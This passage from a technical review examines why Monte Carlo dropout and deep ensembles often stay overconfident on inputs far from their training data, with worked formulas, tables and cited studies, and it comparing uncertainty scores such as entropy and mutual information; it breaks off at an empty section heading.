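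When every pass agrees, estimated confidence goes to 1 and every measure of disagreement goes to 0. A tester could mistake this for proof that all the masks agree. More passes bring the estimate closer to 0.977, but they do not make the method more cautious. For a share s and T passes, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/T). With 50 passes, this is about 0.02 for a share of 0.977 and 0.07 for a share of 0.6.

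Anyone measuring confidence along a ray should also reuse the same masks at every scale. *Uncertainty Quality*, another chapter of Gal's thesis, contrasts drawing one mask for a whole test set with drawing a new mask for each test point. Both methods give the same vote share at any single input, but new masks at each scale add sampling noise that can look like a change in confidence with distance.

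### What the masks share

The masks are independent draws, but all of them act on one set of trained weights. A simple model measures the effect. Suppose that training leaves the contributions cᵢ independent across units, with mean zero and equal variance, so that it has no tendency to favour either class far away. The slopes of two separately trained networks are then uncorrelated, and the networks agree on the winning class half the time. For two masks of one network, the slopes have correlation 1 − p, because the masks share a fraction of about 1 − p of their surviving units. Treating the slopes as Gaussian, the chance that the two masks agree is

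1/2 + arcsin(1 − p)/π

Two dropout masks agree with probability 0.67 at a drop rate of 0.5 and 0.86 at a rate of 0.1. Real ensemble members also share tendencies, so they agree more than half the time, but masks have an additional reason to agree because they use the same trained weights.

The shared weights also matter to a disagreement about the shape of dropout's distribution. Gal and Ghahramani expected many separate peaks, because each column of weights is either present or zero. *Quantifying Model Uncertainty of Neural Network-based Turbulence Closures* (2024) argues that the coupling between masks probably produces a single peak. Both descriptions are correct for last-layer dropout, because each weight takes one of two values, while the logit gap sums many such weights and so follows a single bell curve around the full network's prediction. Gillis and Trappenberg therefore attribute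 the strongest uncertainty only to methods that train several full networks, which can reach very different solutions.

When dropout is applied in earlier layers, removing a unit changes the inputs to all later layers. This can switch other units on or off and put each mask's subnetwork in a different outer linear region. Confidence still settles at a vote share, but the contributions no longer add up independently, so the formula fails and the tester has to count votes.

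*Uncertainty Quality* points out that a network with a single input and an input drop rate of 0.5 loses that input under half its dropout masks. Those masks therefore give the same prediction however far the input is scaled. If that prediction were an even split between two classes and all other masks agreed on one class, confidence would settle at 0.75. But the same masks would also make predictions on the training data less certain, and the thesis sets input dropout to zero for these experiments. For an image with thousands of pixels, the chance of dropping them all is negligible.

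### Gal and Ghahramani's Bayesian argument

Gal and Ghahramani had a theoretical reason to treat the spread across masks as uncertainty. Bayesian inference starts from a prior distribution over the weights ω and updates it with the data to obtain a posterior. The exact posterior of a neural network is out of reach, so variational inference picks a simpler family of distributions q and searches it for the one closest to the posterior. It does this by minimising

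−E_q[ log p(Y | X, ω) ] + KL(q ‖ prior)

The first term is small when networks drawn from q fit the training labels Y. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as q moves away from the prior.

Their q takes a learned matrix for each layer and sets random columns to zero, so a draw from q is a dropout mask. Estimating the first term with one fresh mask per example gives the ordinary dropout training loss. With a Gaussian prior, the second term is approximately a penalty on squared weights, known as weight decay. Ordinary dropout training therefore fits an approximate posterior to a deep Gaussian process, a model that stacks several layers of random functions. The optimiser adjusts the learned matrices but not the drop rate, which the engineer sets.

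A sketch in their paper shows how this should help a classifier. Far from the data, passing a single function through the softmax gives a probability of 1, while averaging over a wide band of functions gives a more moderate probability. Averaging can help, but the band's centre moves away from zero as fast as the band widens, so distance alone never makes the band wide enough to include both classes.

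"Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation" tested extrapolation on a regression task. Its networks had four or five hidden layers of 1,024 units and drop rates of 0.1 or 0.2. They were trained on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa, then used to predict values beyond the end of the record. None of the models continued the seasonal cycle. With dropout switched off at test time, the network predicted a senseless value with no indication of uncertainty. With Monte Carlo dropout, the ReLU network's error band widened with distance from the data, much as it did for a Gaussian process.

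With tanh units the band stayed bounded, and Gal and Ghahramani had to multiply the standard deviation by eight when plotting it. They attribute the difference to the Gaussian processes that the two kinds of network approximate. The slope calculation explains the difference more directly, since ReLU contributions keep growing along the ray while those of tanh units level off.

Dropout's uncertainty does not always grow outside the training data. In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) fitted a one-dimensional curve to 15, 50 or 150 training points, using a network with two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units and a drop rate of 0.15. Dropout's variance stayed nearly constant, while uncertainty increased outside the data for both a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network trained by sampling. When they combined dropout networks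 trained from different random seeds, the spread looked more like that of the two Bayesian methods, because the networks' predictions differed most where data were scarce.

The two sets of results are compatible because dropout's spread in regression follows the size of the hidden units' contributions, which must eventually grow along a ray but can stay level or shrink over a short stretch. *Bayesian Learning in Structural Dynamics* (2025) lists this spread's growth with input magnitude among dropout's calibration faults. This growth can look like a response to missing data.

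Gal and Ghahramani also reported better test likelihoods than two rival Bayesian methods on all ten regression datasets they tried. The tests used random splits of each dataset, so they measured uncertainty close to the training data. The networks were small, and the drop rates were 0.05 and 0.005. If a classifier's contributions were balanced as in the 60-to-40 example, a rate of 0.005 would put the mean slope 28 standard deviations from zero. A drop rate that suits prediction near the data can therefore leave almost no disagreement among dropout samples far from it.

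### Osband's objection

In a workshop paper of 2016, Ian Osband objected that dropout's spread does not shrink as data accumulate, as a posterior should. Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, corrected and extended his derivation. They consider an output that is simply the sum of H weights, each dropped with probability p, and train it to match targets with average ȳ. Dropout pushes all the weights to the same value, and minimising the squared error gives

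variance = H p(1 − p) ȳ² / (H(1 − p) + p)²

For large H this is close to p/(1 − p) · ȳ²/H, the last-layer formula with H equal contributions of ȳ/H. The variance depends only on the drop rate, the width and the predicted value, not on the number of examples or the noise in the targets.

Verdoja and Kyrki tested the formula with 500 weights and 3,200 targets averaging 10. At a drop rate of 0.5, the formula gives a variance of 0.199. The measured variance increased only from 0.214 to 0.249 when they raised the targets' standard deviation from 1 to 10. In a larger nonlinear network trained on noisy targets with a constant average, a bias term in the last layer removed the spread entirely, because the network stored the constant in the bias, which dropout does not affect, and set its weights to zero.

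Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave a more general version. Their Lemma 1 states that duplicating every training example leaves dropout's distribution unchanged, for any architecture and loss. This is because training minimises an average over examples plus a fixed penalty, and duplication changes neither. Dropout's distribution is therefore the same for one copy of a dataset as for a thousand.

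Osband and colleagues admit that the lemma is somewhat contrived. It also keeps the weight decay fixed regardless of the number of examples, whereas in Gal and Ghahramani's derivation the correct weight decay is inversely proportional to that number. A careful Bayesian user would therefore get somewhat different weights. This weakens the lemma but not the objection, because the drop rate the engineer chooses still sets the spread relative to those weights.

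One observation by Gal and Ghahramani suggests otherwise. Their tanh networks with drop rates of 0.1 and 0.2 had different uncertainty early in training but almost the same uncertainty by the end, so weights can evidently adjust to offset a change of rate. However, they compared the networks visually on one small dataset, and the comparison does not show that the spread shrinks as data are added.

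Dropout has been criticized because the spread of its predictions stays too wide where data are plentiful. Far along a ray, the usual complaint is that the spread is too narrow. Both problems arise because nothing in dropout ties the spread to how well the data determine each weight.

### Tuning the drop rate

The natural reply is to learn the drop rate. *Deep Insights* works this out for linear regression, treating the rate as part of the approximate posterior q. The penalty for the noise that dropout adds to the predictions grows with the number of examples. The term that rewards a spread-out q depends only on the number of weights, so it matters less as data accumulate. With unlimited data, the best drop rate is zero and q shrinks to a single point, as Osband requires.

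Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, made tuning the dropout rate practical for deep networks. They replace the on-off masks with continuous values, so that gradient descent can adjust the rate during training, without training a new network for each candidate rate. They report better calibrated uncertainties. Osband and colleagues accept that this improves the approximation, but note that it does not guarantee how close the result is to exact Bayesian inference.

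Learning the drop rate can also select a poor value. For one assumed noise level, *Deep Insights* found that the variational objective was better with a drop rate of 0.5 than with no dropout, although the likelihood on test data was worse. In a repeat of the experiment with a thousand times as much data, the two measures agreed. The thesis offers several explanations, including that the objective may be too loose a bound for choosing a rate when there is little data.

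A well-tuned dropout rate p can worsen overconfidence far along a ray. As p falls towards zero, so does the standard deviation of the slope, and the vote share tends to 1 unless the contributions cancel exactly. An exact posterior would narrow for the weights that the data determine and stay wide for the rest. A single rate for a whole layer narrows the distribution for all of its weights together, so a large training set can remove disagreement even in directions about which it contains no information.

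Dropout's uncertainty estimates may still rank inputs correctly even if they are poorly scaled. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) found that dropout compressed mutual information into a narrow range. According to the paper, this might be good enough for picking the most uncertain input, but it used a richer approximation because the absolute values also had to be meaningful.

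### The dispute over whether dropout is Bayesian

*Variational Gaussian Dropout is not Bayesian* (2017) questioned the Bayesian reading of a relative of dropout that multiplies units by Gaussian noise. It proved that the prior used in work on that method does not generally lead to a proper posterior, meaning one whose total probability is finite. Without a proper posterior, q has nothing to approximate. This result does not refute Gal and Ghahramani, who used on-off masks and a Gaussian prior.

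The q constructed in *Deep Insights* puts positive probability on weights that are exactly zero, while a Gaussian prior gives such weights probability zero, so the divergence between the two is infinite. The paper handles this by replacing each exact value with a very narrow Gaussian, and acknowledges that the bound becomes looser as the Gaussians narrow.

Gal's thesis, *Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, also relates dropout to a spike-and-slab prior, which gives each weight a positive chance of being exactly zero and fits on-off masks much better. Under some priors of this kind, the engineer's prior assumptions determine the drop rate, which is a principled reason not to learn it from data. But the rate then reflects a belief held before seeing the data, which is Osband's main point.

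Even a sound Bayesian derivation of dropout would not alone make a classifier cautious far from its training data. With an exact posterior over ReLU networks, the confidence in a class also settles at the share of networks that predict that class.

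## When members disagree and when they do not

Members of an ensemble differ only in their random seeds. For the vote share to settle below 1, some seeds must produce members that predict a different class far along the ray. Wherever the training data are informative, they push every member towards the same answer, so disagreement must come from what the data do not determine. For a linear model, a short calculation gives exactly how much the data leave undetermined.

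### What training leaves at its starting value

Take a model that predicts the number w·x, and train it by gradient descent from random starting weights w₀, with fewer training examples than weights. For examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), the gradient of half the squared error is

Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

This is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so training never changes the component of w orthogonal to their span. If the labels contain no noise and a linear model can fit them, the component inside the span reaches the same solution w* from every starting point.

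Any input x splits into a part x∥ inside the span and a part x⊥ orthogonal to it. After training, a member predicts

w*·x∥ + w₀·x⊥

If the starting weights are independent Gaussians with mean zero and standard deviation σ₀, the members' predictions have standard deviation σ₀‖x⊥‖, where ‖x⊥‖ is the length of the orthogonal part of the input. Young proves this for gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps.

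Suppose that inputs have two coordinates, every training input lies on the first axis, and the fitted weight there is 1. At the input (3, 4), a member predicts 3 + 4w₂, where w₂ is its untouched starting weight. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 4σ₀. Scaling the input by α multiplies both by α, so if the sign of the prediction chooses between two classes, the vote share stays at Φ(3/(4σ₀)) along the whole ray. Other directions work the same way:

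| Direction of the ray | Vote share, σ₀ = 0.1 | Vote share, σ₀ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), inside the span | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (3, 4) | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| (1, 10) | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| (0, 1), orthogonal to the span | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With a small initialization, ensemble members disagree only in directions almost orthogonal to the training data. Along (3, 4), most of the input lies outside the span of the data, but at σ₀ = 0.1 the part determined by the data still decides almost every member's prediction.

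Weight decay reduces even this source of disagreement. It shrinks all weights at each step, and no gradient counteracts the shrinkage in the orthogonal directions. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay coefficient of 0.0005, each step multiplies the orthogonal component by 0.99995. Training for 200 passes over 50,000 examples in batches of 128 takes about 78,000 steps, after which 2% of the initial spread remains. More remains if the learning rate falls during training, as it usually does.

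Large datasets usually vary at least slightly in every direction of the input space, but they may hardly vary in some. If the loss averages over the examples, each step of gradient descent multiplies the difference between members along a principal direction of the data by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the mean squared value of the inputs in that direction. With η = 0.1 and 10,000 steps, members keep 90% of their initial difference where λ = 0.0001 and less than 0.01% of it where λ = 0.01. Stopping early therefore preserves disagreement in the directions in which the inputs vary least.

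When a linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly, longer training with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, makes the members agree more. The gradient is still a sum of multiples of the training inputs, so the orthogonal component of the weights keeps its random initial value. But larger weights always lower the loss, so the component inside the span, which the members share, keeps growing for as long as training continues. Adding weight decay gives the loss a single minimum, and members that all reach it are identical.

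This last conclusion does not apply to deep networks, because their loss has many minima. It takes experiments to find out how differently the networks at those minima behave far from the data.

### Inputs that never vary in training

Part of the linear argument also holds unchanged for deep networks. The gradient of a first-layer weight is its input value multiplied by an error signal from later layers. The corner pixels of MNIST digits are always black, with value zero, so the loss never changes the weights attached to them. These weights keep their random starting values unless weight decay shrinks them towards zero.

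Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, proved the Bayesian counterpart. If an input feature is zero in every training example, and its weight is independent of the others under the prior, then the posterior for that weight equals the prior. Each network drawn from the exact posterior therefore has its own random weights on the corner pixels. Ordinary training with weight decay, which is equivalent to a Gaussian prior, sets those weights to zero, where the prior's density is highest.

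Suppose that a corner pixel now grows without limit while the rest of the image stays the same. In networks drawn from the posterior, the hidden units receive ever larger random inputs, so the networks can easily predict different classes. In an ensemble trained with enough weight decay, the pixel has no effect, so the ensemble classifies the altered image exactly as it would the original, with the same confidence.

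In experiments, disagreement of this kind lowered accuracy on corrupted images. Izmailov and colleagues sampled posteriors with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a computationally demanding method that comes close to exact Bayesian inference. They compared the averaged prediction with a single ordinary network and with a deep ensemble of ten. On heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, Bayesian averaging over a 20-layer residual network reached 44% accuracy, against 69% for one ordinary network, although it was more than 5 percentage points better on clean images. With a convolutional network on MNIST digits altered by fog or changed brightness, one Bayesian version did no better than guessing, while the deep ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy.

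When fog makes ensemble members disagree at random, accuracy suffers, because a foggy digit still has a correct label. The same disagreement would be useful on a far input made of noise, which has no correct label, because it would keep the ensemble from becoming certain. Izmailov and colleagues repaired the accuracy with a prior that gives low variance to first-layer weights in directions orthogonal to the data, but this prior would also remove most of the disagreement in those directions. They tested accuracy on corrupted images and on images from related datasets, not how posterior samples disagree as an input is scaled without limit.

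Where the training data contain no information about some of the weights, the prior alone determines how far posterior samples of those weights spread. A deep ensemble has no explicit prior over them, only an initialization scale and a weight-decay coefficient, which engineers usually choose to make training work.

### Young's two training regimes

Young uses this as a general objection to interpreting ensemble disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. In the linear model, a Bayesian prior with standard deviation τ on each weight gives a posterior standard deviation of τ‖x⊥‖. The ensemble's variance is therefore wrong by a factor of (σ₀/τ)², whose size depends on the initialization.

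To check the formula, Young trained ensembles of 256 linear models, each with 60 weights, on 20 examples at eleven initialization scales from about 0.03 to 10. The measured variances matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%. With τ = 1, the measured variances ranged from about a thousandth of the correct value to a hundred times the correct value, and were correct only when σ₀ equaled τ.

A linear regression ensemble with the wrong initialization scale still ranks inputs by uncertainty exactly as this Bayesian posterior would, because both standard deviations are proportional to ‖x⊥‖ and so differ only by a constant factor. This factor matters more in classification, where the vote share depends on the spread relative to the mean. Lowering σ₀ from 1 to 0.1 raised the vote share along (3, 4) from 0.77 to almost 1.

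Young's other theorem covers networks that learn from many small datasets and take a new dataset as part of their input. It makes three assumptions:

- The network can represent the best possible prediction, and that prediction is the only minimum of the training loss.
- With enough training, the network converges to it from almost any seed.
- The measure of disagreement is bounded and continuous, and it is zero when all members agree.

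All members then converge to the same prediction, so their disagreement tends to zero however many there are, but the uncertainty of the problem itself does not change.

In Young's example, inputs come from two locations. All training labels come from the first and are fair coin flips. At the second, the label is 1 with probability 0.1 or 0.9, depending on a hidden bit that the training labels give no information about. The mutual information between the hidden bit and the next label at the second location is 0.368 nats, but in ensembles of eight small networks, measured disagreement fell from 0.231 nats after 10 training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000.

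No amount of data from the first location reduces this uncertainty, but five labels from the second would reduce it to at most 0.08 nats. Young therefore rejects the common definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more training data would remove, and cites D'Angelo and Henning's *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (2021) as one of the works that treat "epistemic" and "reducible" as synonyms. Young expects the objection that most people mean reducible by some data, not necessarily more of the same. Young's answer is that systems that respond to high disagreement by collecting more of the same data still rely on the literal definition.

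In the coin example, every member learns to predict 0.5 because its training tasks included both values of the hidden bit. The average is therefore also 0.5, which is the ideal confidence, even though the members do not disagree. An ordinary ReLU classifier never trains on alternative versions of the world, so when members agree far along a ray, their average prediction is certain. Young considers the linear theorem the closer model for an ensemble trained on one fixed dataset.

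Jain and Bates reach a more favourable view of ensembles, and their assumptions explain the difference. They prove that for a large number of examples n, the mutual information at an input is approximately

(1/2n) Σₖ σₖ² / pₖ

where pₖ is the true probability of class k and σₖ²/n is the variance of its estimate. The formula involves the inverse of the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how strongly the data constrain each combination of weights. Along a direction absent from the data, that matrix is zero and has no inverse. Their theorem therefore supports disagreement as a measure of uncertainty where the data constrain the model, and it does not apply to the directions in which a far input is least familiar.

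### The arithmetic of seeds

Suppose that 90% of seeds produce networks that predict class A far along some ray, and 10% produce networks that predict class B. The confidence of an infinite ensemble would tend to 0.9. With five members, the probability that all of them predict A is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, in which case confidence tends to 1. There is a 33% chance that four predict A and one predicts B, which gives a confidence of 0.8, and the remaining 8% covers every other split. An engineer uses only one such ensemble, so its confidence can differ from the average over many five-member ensembles, which is close to 0.9.

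| Share of seeds for the favourite | Five members unanimous | Ten members unanimous | Members needed for a 95% chance of dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.002 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 29 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 299 |

Adding members, like adding dropout passes, makes the method less likely to miss disagreement, but it doesn't make the method more cautious. If 1% of seeds produce networks that predict another class, an ensemble of 299 networks would probably include at least one of them, but it would still be about 99% confident. A larger test set doesn't compensate for a small ensemble. Even with ten thousand noise images, the same five networks classify every image, so one unusual seed can affect the entire result.

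The logits contain more information than the votes. In the outer linear region, the gap between two logits grows at a constant rate, or slope, which can be found by evaluating each member at two large input scales. For example, if five members have slopes of 2.1, 1.4, 0.9, 1.7 and 0.4 in favour of class A, all five vote for A and the measured vote share is 1. The mean slope is 1.3 and the standard deviation is 0.67, so the mean is 1.95 standard deviations above zero. If slopes across seeds are roughly Gaussian, about 97% of seeds favour A. Five slopes give only a rough estimate, but it distinguishes this case from one in which the vote is also unanimous but every slope is near 10.

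### Evidence that seeds reach different functions

The best-known explanation for the success of deep ensembles is that networks trained from different seeds settle in separate regions of the loss landscape and compute different functions. Gillis and Trappenberg still give this explanation in their 2026 survey. The evidence comes from *Deep Ensembles*, in which Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) trained three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with test accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%. They also trained the most accurate design on CIFAR-100 and a larger network on ImageNet.

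The distance between two networks' weights is weak evidence that they compute different functions, because reordering a network's hidden units changes its weight vector but not its function. Fort and colleagues therefore also counted the test images on which two networks predicted different classes. Networks trained from different seeds had nearly orthogonal weight vectors and disagreed much more often than successive snapshots of a single training run did.

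They then compared networks trained from separate seeds with networks sampled around one trained solution in four ways, including dropout and two kinds of Gaussian distribution. The sampled networks' predictions stayed close to those of the network they came from. At equal accuracy, separately trained networks disagreed more than networks sampled by any of the four methods, and the gap grew with harder datasets and more powerful networks. This supports the expectation that dropout masks agree more often than ensemble members do.

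Fort and colleagues measured disagreement on ordinary test images, where the networks' accuracy limits how much they can disagree. Two networks that are each right on 90% of images can disagree on at most 20%, since they agree wherever both are right. Far from the training data, disagreement has no such upper limit, but it has no guaranteed minimum either. Networks that make different mistakes on photographs of cats may all classify scaled noise as "frog".

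Fort and colleagues' measure of disagreement is still the right one to use far from the training data. If a share q of members choose the more popular of two classes, two random members disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), so a disagreement rate of 18% on a far input means that 90% of members choose the same class. They also note that cross-entropy makes the weights grow steadily during training. In the linear classifier, the same growth made members agree more often, which is a reason to measure disagreement on far inputs at the end of training rather than early on.

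### Evidence that larger members agree

If wider networks learn more similar functions, then improving each member could reduce the ensemble's disagreement. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) begins with an ensemble whose members are themselves large ensembles. As each sub-ensemble grows, its average approaches the average over all seeds, so the sub-ensembles must come to agree.

Kirsch demonstrated this with 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10, first treating each network as its own member and then combining them into larger groups, up to two groups of twelve. On SVHN house numbers, which the networks had never seen, mutual information between groups fell towards zero as the groups grew. The AUROC for using mutual information to separate house numbers from CIFAR-10 images fell slowly. The networks still disagreed, but increasingly within groups rather than between them, and the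 average over all 24 networks was the same in every arrangement.

Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network behaves like an ensemble internally, because each layer averages over many units. To test this, he trained ensembles of ten small networks on MNIST at several widths. Mutual information, which measures disagreement between members, fell as width increased, both on MNIST and on images of clothing and house numbers, while accuracy stayed about the same. The ensembles of wider networks were slightly better at separating clothing from digits, even though their members disagreed less.

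Kirsch also trained ten masks on one of the widest networks, choosing them to differ from one another while keeping the training loss low. The ten subnetworks had nearly as much mutual information as ten separately trained networks. Dropout draws its masks at random, without training them to differ. Kirsch says the results fit his hypothesis but don't prove it.

If the hypothesis is right, it matters far from the data because a network averages internally before the softmax, which, like averaging logits, does not cap confidence. No amount of diversity inside one wide network can therefore keep that network uncertain.

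Kirsch links the effect to neural tangent kernel theory, which describes infinitely wide networks, and states that all seeds produce the same function in this limit. This holds only if the networks' outputs are negligible before training. In the theory, a very wide network trained on squared error behaves like a linear model in its weights, so the part of its initial random output that the data do not determine survives training, just as w₀·x⊥ does. Infinite width therefore removes only some of the randomness between seeds, and the rest depends on the initialization scale.

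*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) analyses a model without this leftover noise. In its random-feature networks, the first layer is random and fixed, and training fits only the last layer, choosing the smallest weights that match the training data exactly. Members therefore differ only because their random features differ. When each member has more features than there are training examples, an infinite ensemble and a single infinitely wide network make the same prediction at any given input.

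The variance across members therefore equals the expected squared difference between one member and the infinitely wide network. Dern and colleagues conclude that ensemble variance measures how much a prediction would change if the network were larger, and in general does not reflect missing data. They also cite experiments by Abe and colleagues, in which the predictions of four ordinary residual networks closely tracked those of a single network four times as wide, on both familiar and unfamiliar images.

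The variance among ensemble members measures missing data in one case, when the random features follow a Gaussian distribution. It is then proportional to the variance of a Gaussian process and inversely proportional to D − N − 1, where D is the number of features and N the number of examples. With 200 ReLU features and six training points, however, the two variances had clearly different shapes across the input range. Changing the initialization scale in Young's linear model rescales the spread, but with ReLU features the variance can also rank inputs in the wrong order.

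In the Gaussian case, widening the network can remove nearly all the useful disagreement between members without any new data. Suppose the sign of the prediction chooses between two classes, and the mean prediction at some far input lies one standard deviation from zero. About 84% of members then vote for the same class. Making D − N − 1 four times as large halves the standard deviation and raises that share to 97.7%, and making it sixteen times as large raises the share to 99.997%.

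The equivalence between ensembles and wide networks concerns averages of real-valued outputs, so for classifiers it describes averaging logits, not probabilities. The proof covers smooth approximations of the ReLU, not the ReLU itself, and assumes little or no weight decay. But the equivalence holds at every input, so it applies directly to inputs far from the training data, unlike the experiments on ordinary photographs.

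### Agreement that comes from the architecture

Members can also agree for reasons other than width. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* tested ensembles of graph neural networks, which pass messages between neighbouring nodes in a graph, such as a molecule or road map. Members barely disagreed across eight datasets. In classification, the epistemic part of the uncertainty rarely exceeded a tenth of its maximum value.

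The clearest failure was in predicting traffic speeds on a road network. A five-member ensemble had a negative log-likelihood of 2.39 (lower is better), only slightly better than a single network's 2.51 and much worse than the 1.37 of a baseline that gave every road the same prediction. A Gaussian process scored 0.98, and its uncertainty increased with distance from the measured roads. The ensemble's uncertainty was low almost everywhere and sometimes peaked at roads whose speeds it had seen in training.

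These members had learned different weights. Averaging the weights into one network generally made predictions worse than a single member's, which suggests that the weights lay in different regions of the loss landscape. Fort and colleagues used separate minima to explain diversity among members, but this result suggests that networks in separate minima can compute almost identical functions.

The paper explains the agreement by smoothness. At a labelled node, every member fits the label, so its deviation from the ensemble average is close to zero. Message passing makes neighbouring nodes receive similar predictions, so the deviation can grow only slowly from one node to the next. When members fit the labels exactly, the total variance over all nodes is at most

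(ρ − E) / λ

Here ρ is an upper limit on the average roughness of the members' predictions, where roughness is the sum of squared differences between neighbouring nodes over the graph. E is the least roughness a prediction can have while fitting the labels, and λ is small when some nodes are poorly connected to labelled ones. Members can disagree strongly only if their predictions are rougher than the labels require or if some nodes are nearly cut off from the labelled ones.

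To test dataset shift, the researchers trained on sparsely connected neighbourhoods and tested on dense ones. On one dataset, the share of variance that the ensemble explained fell from 0.60 to 0.36, yet the ensemble assigned less than 3% more likelihood to the correct answers than a single network did. They split the data by graph structure, not by the size of the node features, so the test does not show what happens along a ray away from the training data.

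The smoothness argument relies on message passing and does not transfer to an ordinary image classifier. In a small example on a chain of 100 nodes, the members of a fully connected ensemble, which ignored the links between nodes, fitted the same labels but disagreed freely at the nodes between the labelled ones. An engineer who wants to know whether an ensemble's members will disagree far from the training data therefore needs to measure their disagreement with the architecture, width and training schedule in use.

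## Choosing an uncertainty score

To reject doubtful inputs, a system has to reduce the members' predictions to one number and compare it with a threshold. Let pₘₖ be the probability that member m gives class k, and let p̄ₖ be the average of pₘₖ over the M members. Four scores are common, and a higher value of each means more uncertainty:

- one minus confidence: 1 − maxₖ p̄ₖ
- predictive entropy: H(p̄) = −Σₖ p̄ₖ ln p̄ₖ
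- mutual information: H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ)
- class variance: (1/K) Σₖ (1/M) Σₘ (pₘₖ − p̄ₖ)²

With natural logarithms, entropy is in nats and ranges from 0, when one class has all the probability, to ln K, when all K classes are equally likely. Predictive entropy and one minus confidence use only the average prediction, so they reflect uncertainty from any source. Mutual information and class variance are zero whenever all members give the same probabilities, so they measure only disagreement between members.

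Mutual information is the predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. Many researchers treat that average as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty and mutual information as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, which makes predictive entropy the sum of the two. *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023) traces this use of mutual information to Houlsby and colleagues.

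Class variance is closely related to mutual information. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, showed that replacing ln p in the formula for mutual information with its first-order approximation, p − 1, gives K times the class variance. The approximation is accurate only for probabilities near 1, so the two scores can differ a good deal in size, but they usually rise and fall together.

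### Limits along a ray

Far along almost every ray, each member's prediction tends to a one-hot vector, whose entropy is 0. The term that mutual information subtracts therefore vanishes. Predictive entropy and mutual information become equal, and both tend to the entropy of the vote shares:

−Σₖ sₖ ln sₖ, where sₖ = nₖ/M

One minus confidence tends to 1 minus the largest vote share, and class variance tends to (1/K) Σₖ sₖ(1 − sₖ). Multiplied by K, this last limit is the probability that two members drawn at random, with replacement, vote for different classes. Ulmer and Cinà proved that the scores converge, and the vote shares supply the values. Five members can split in only seven ways:

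| Votes | One minus confidence | Entropy and mutual information (nats) | K × class variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, 1 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 3, 2 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 0.6 | 1.05 | 0.64 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 1.33 | 0.72 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.8 | 1.61 | 0.80 |

The scores rank the splits in the same order, except that one minus confidence does not separate some of them. Far along a ray, the predictive entropy of a five-member ensemble has a limit of at most ln 5 ≈ 1.61, however many classes there are, which is a disadvantage on problems with many classes. For example, if every member spreads its probability evenly over six dog breeds for a familiar photograph, the predictive entropy is ln 6 ≈ 1.79, which is higher than that limit.

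The scores can also move in opposite directions on the way to their common limit. For the earlier example of five members and three classes, whose votes split three, one and one, they take these values:

| Scale α | Predictive entropy | Average entropy of members | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.06 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 1.01 | 0.19 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.95 |

As α rises from 1 to 100, the members go from making similar, uncertain predictions to making conflicting, fully confident ones. Predictive entropy falls slightly over this range, while mutual information rises more than twentyfold. A plot of predictive entropy could therefore suggest that the ensemble grows more certain with distance, while a plot of mutual information could suggest that it grows less certain.

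### Three inputs

The practical difference between entropy and mutual information appears when the familiar data include ambiguous inputs, such as a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7. Suppose that every member has learned to give such an input the probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0). Compare it with two far inputs:

| Input | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Far, votes split 3, 1, 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
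| Far, votes unanimous | 0 | 0 |
| Familiar but ambiguous | 0.69 | 0 |

Predictive entropy ranks the ambiguous familiar input above the unanimous far one, which is the wrong order for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Mutual information gives both inputs 0, so it cannot separate them, but it does help when the votes are split. A far input with votes split three to two has an entropy of 0.67, just below the ambiguous digit's 0.69, so entropy again gets the order wrong. Mutual information gets it right, with 0.67 for the far input and 0 for the digit.

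One minus confidence does even worse. It gives the ambiguous digit a score of 0.5 but the far input with votes of three, one and one only 0.4, so it reverses a pair that entropy ranks correctly.

No score computed from the members' probabilities can distinguish a far input on which every member outputs (1, 0, 0) from an easy familiar digit, because both produce the same set of probabilities. In real networks, members usually differ a little on familiar inputs, so their mutual information there is slightly above zero, and a far input on which they agree completely is ranked as less uncertain than the familiar ones. If the members agree completely on most far inputs, the AUROC falls below 50%.

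### Evidence from image classifiers

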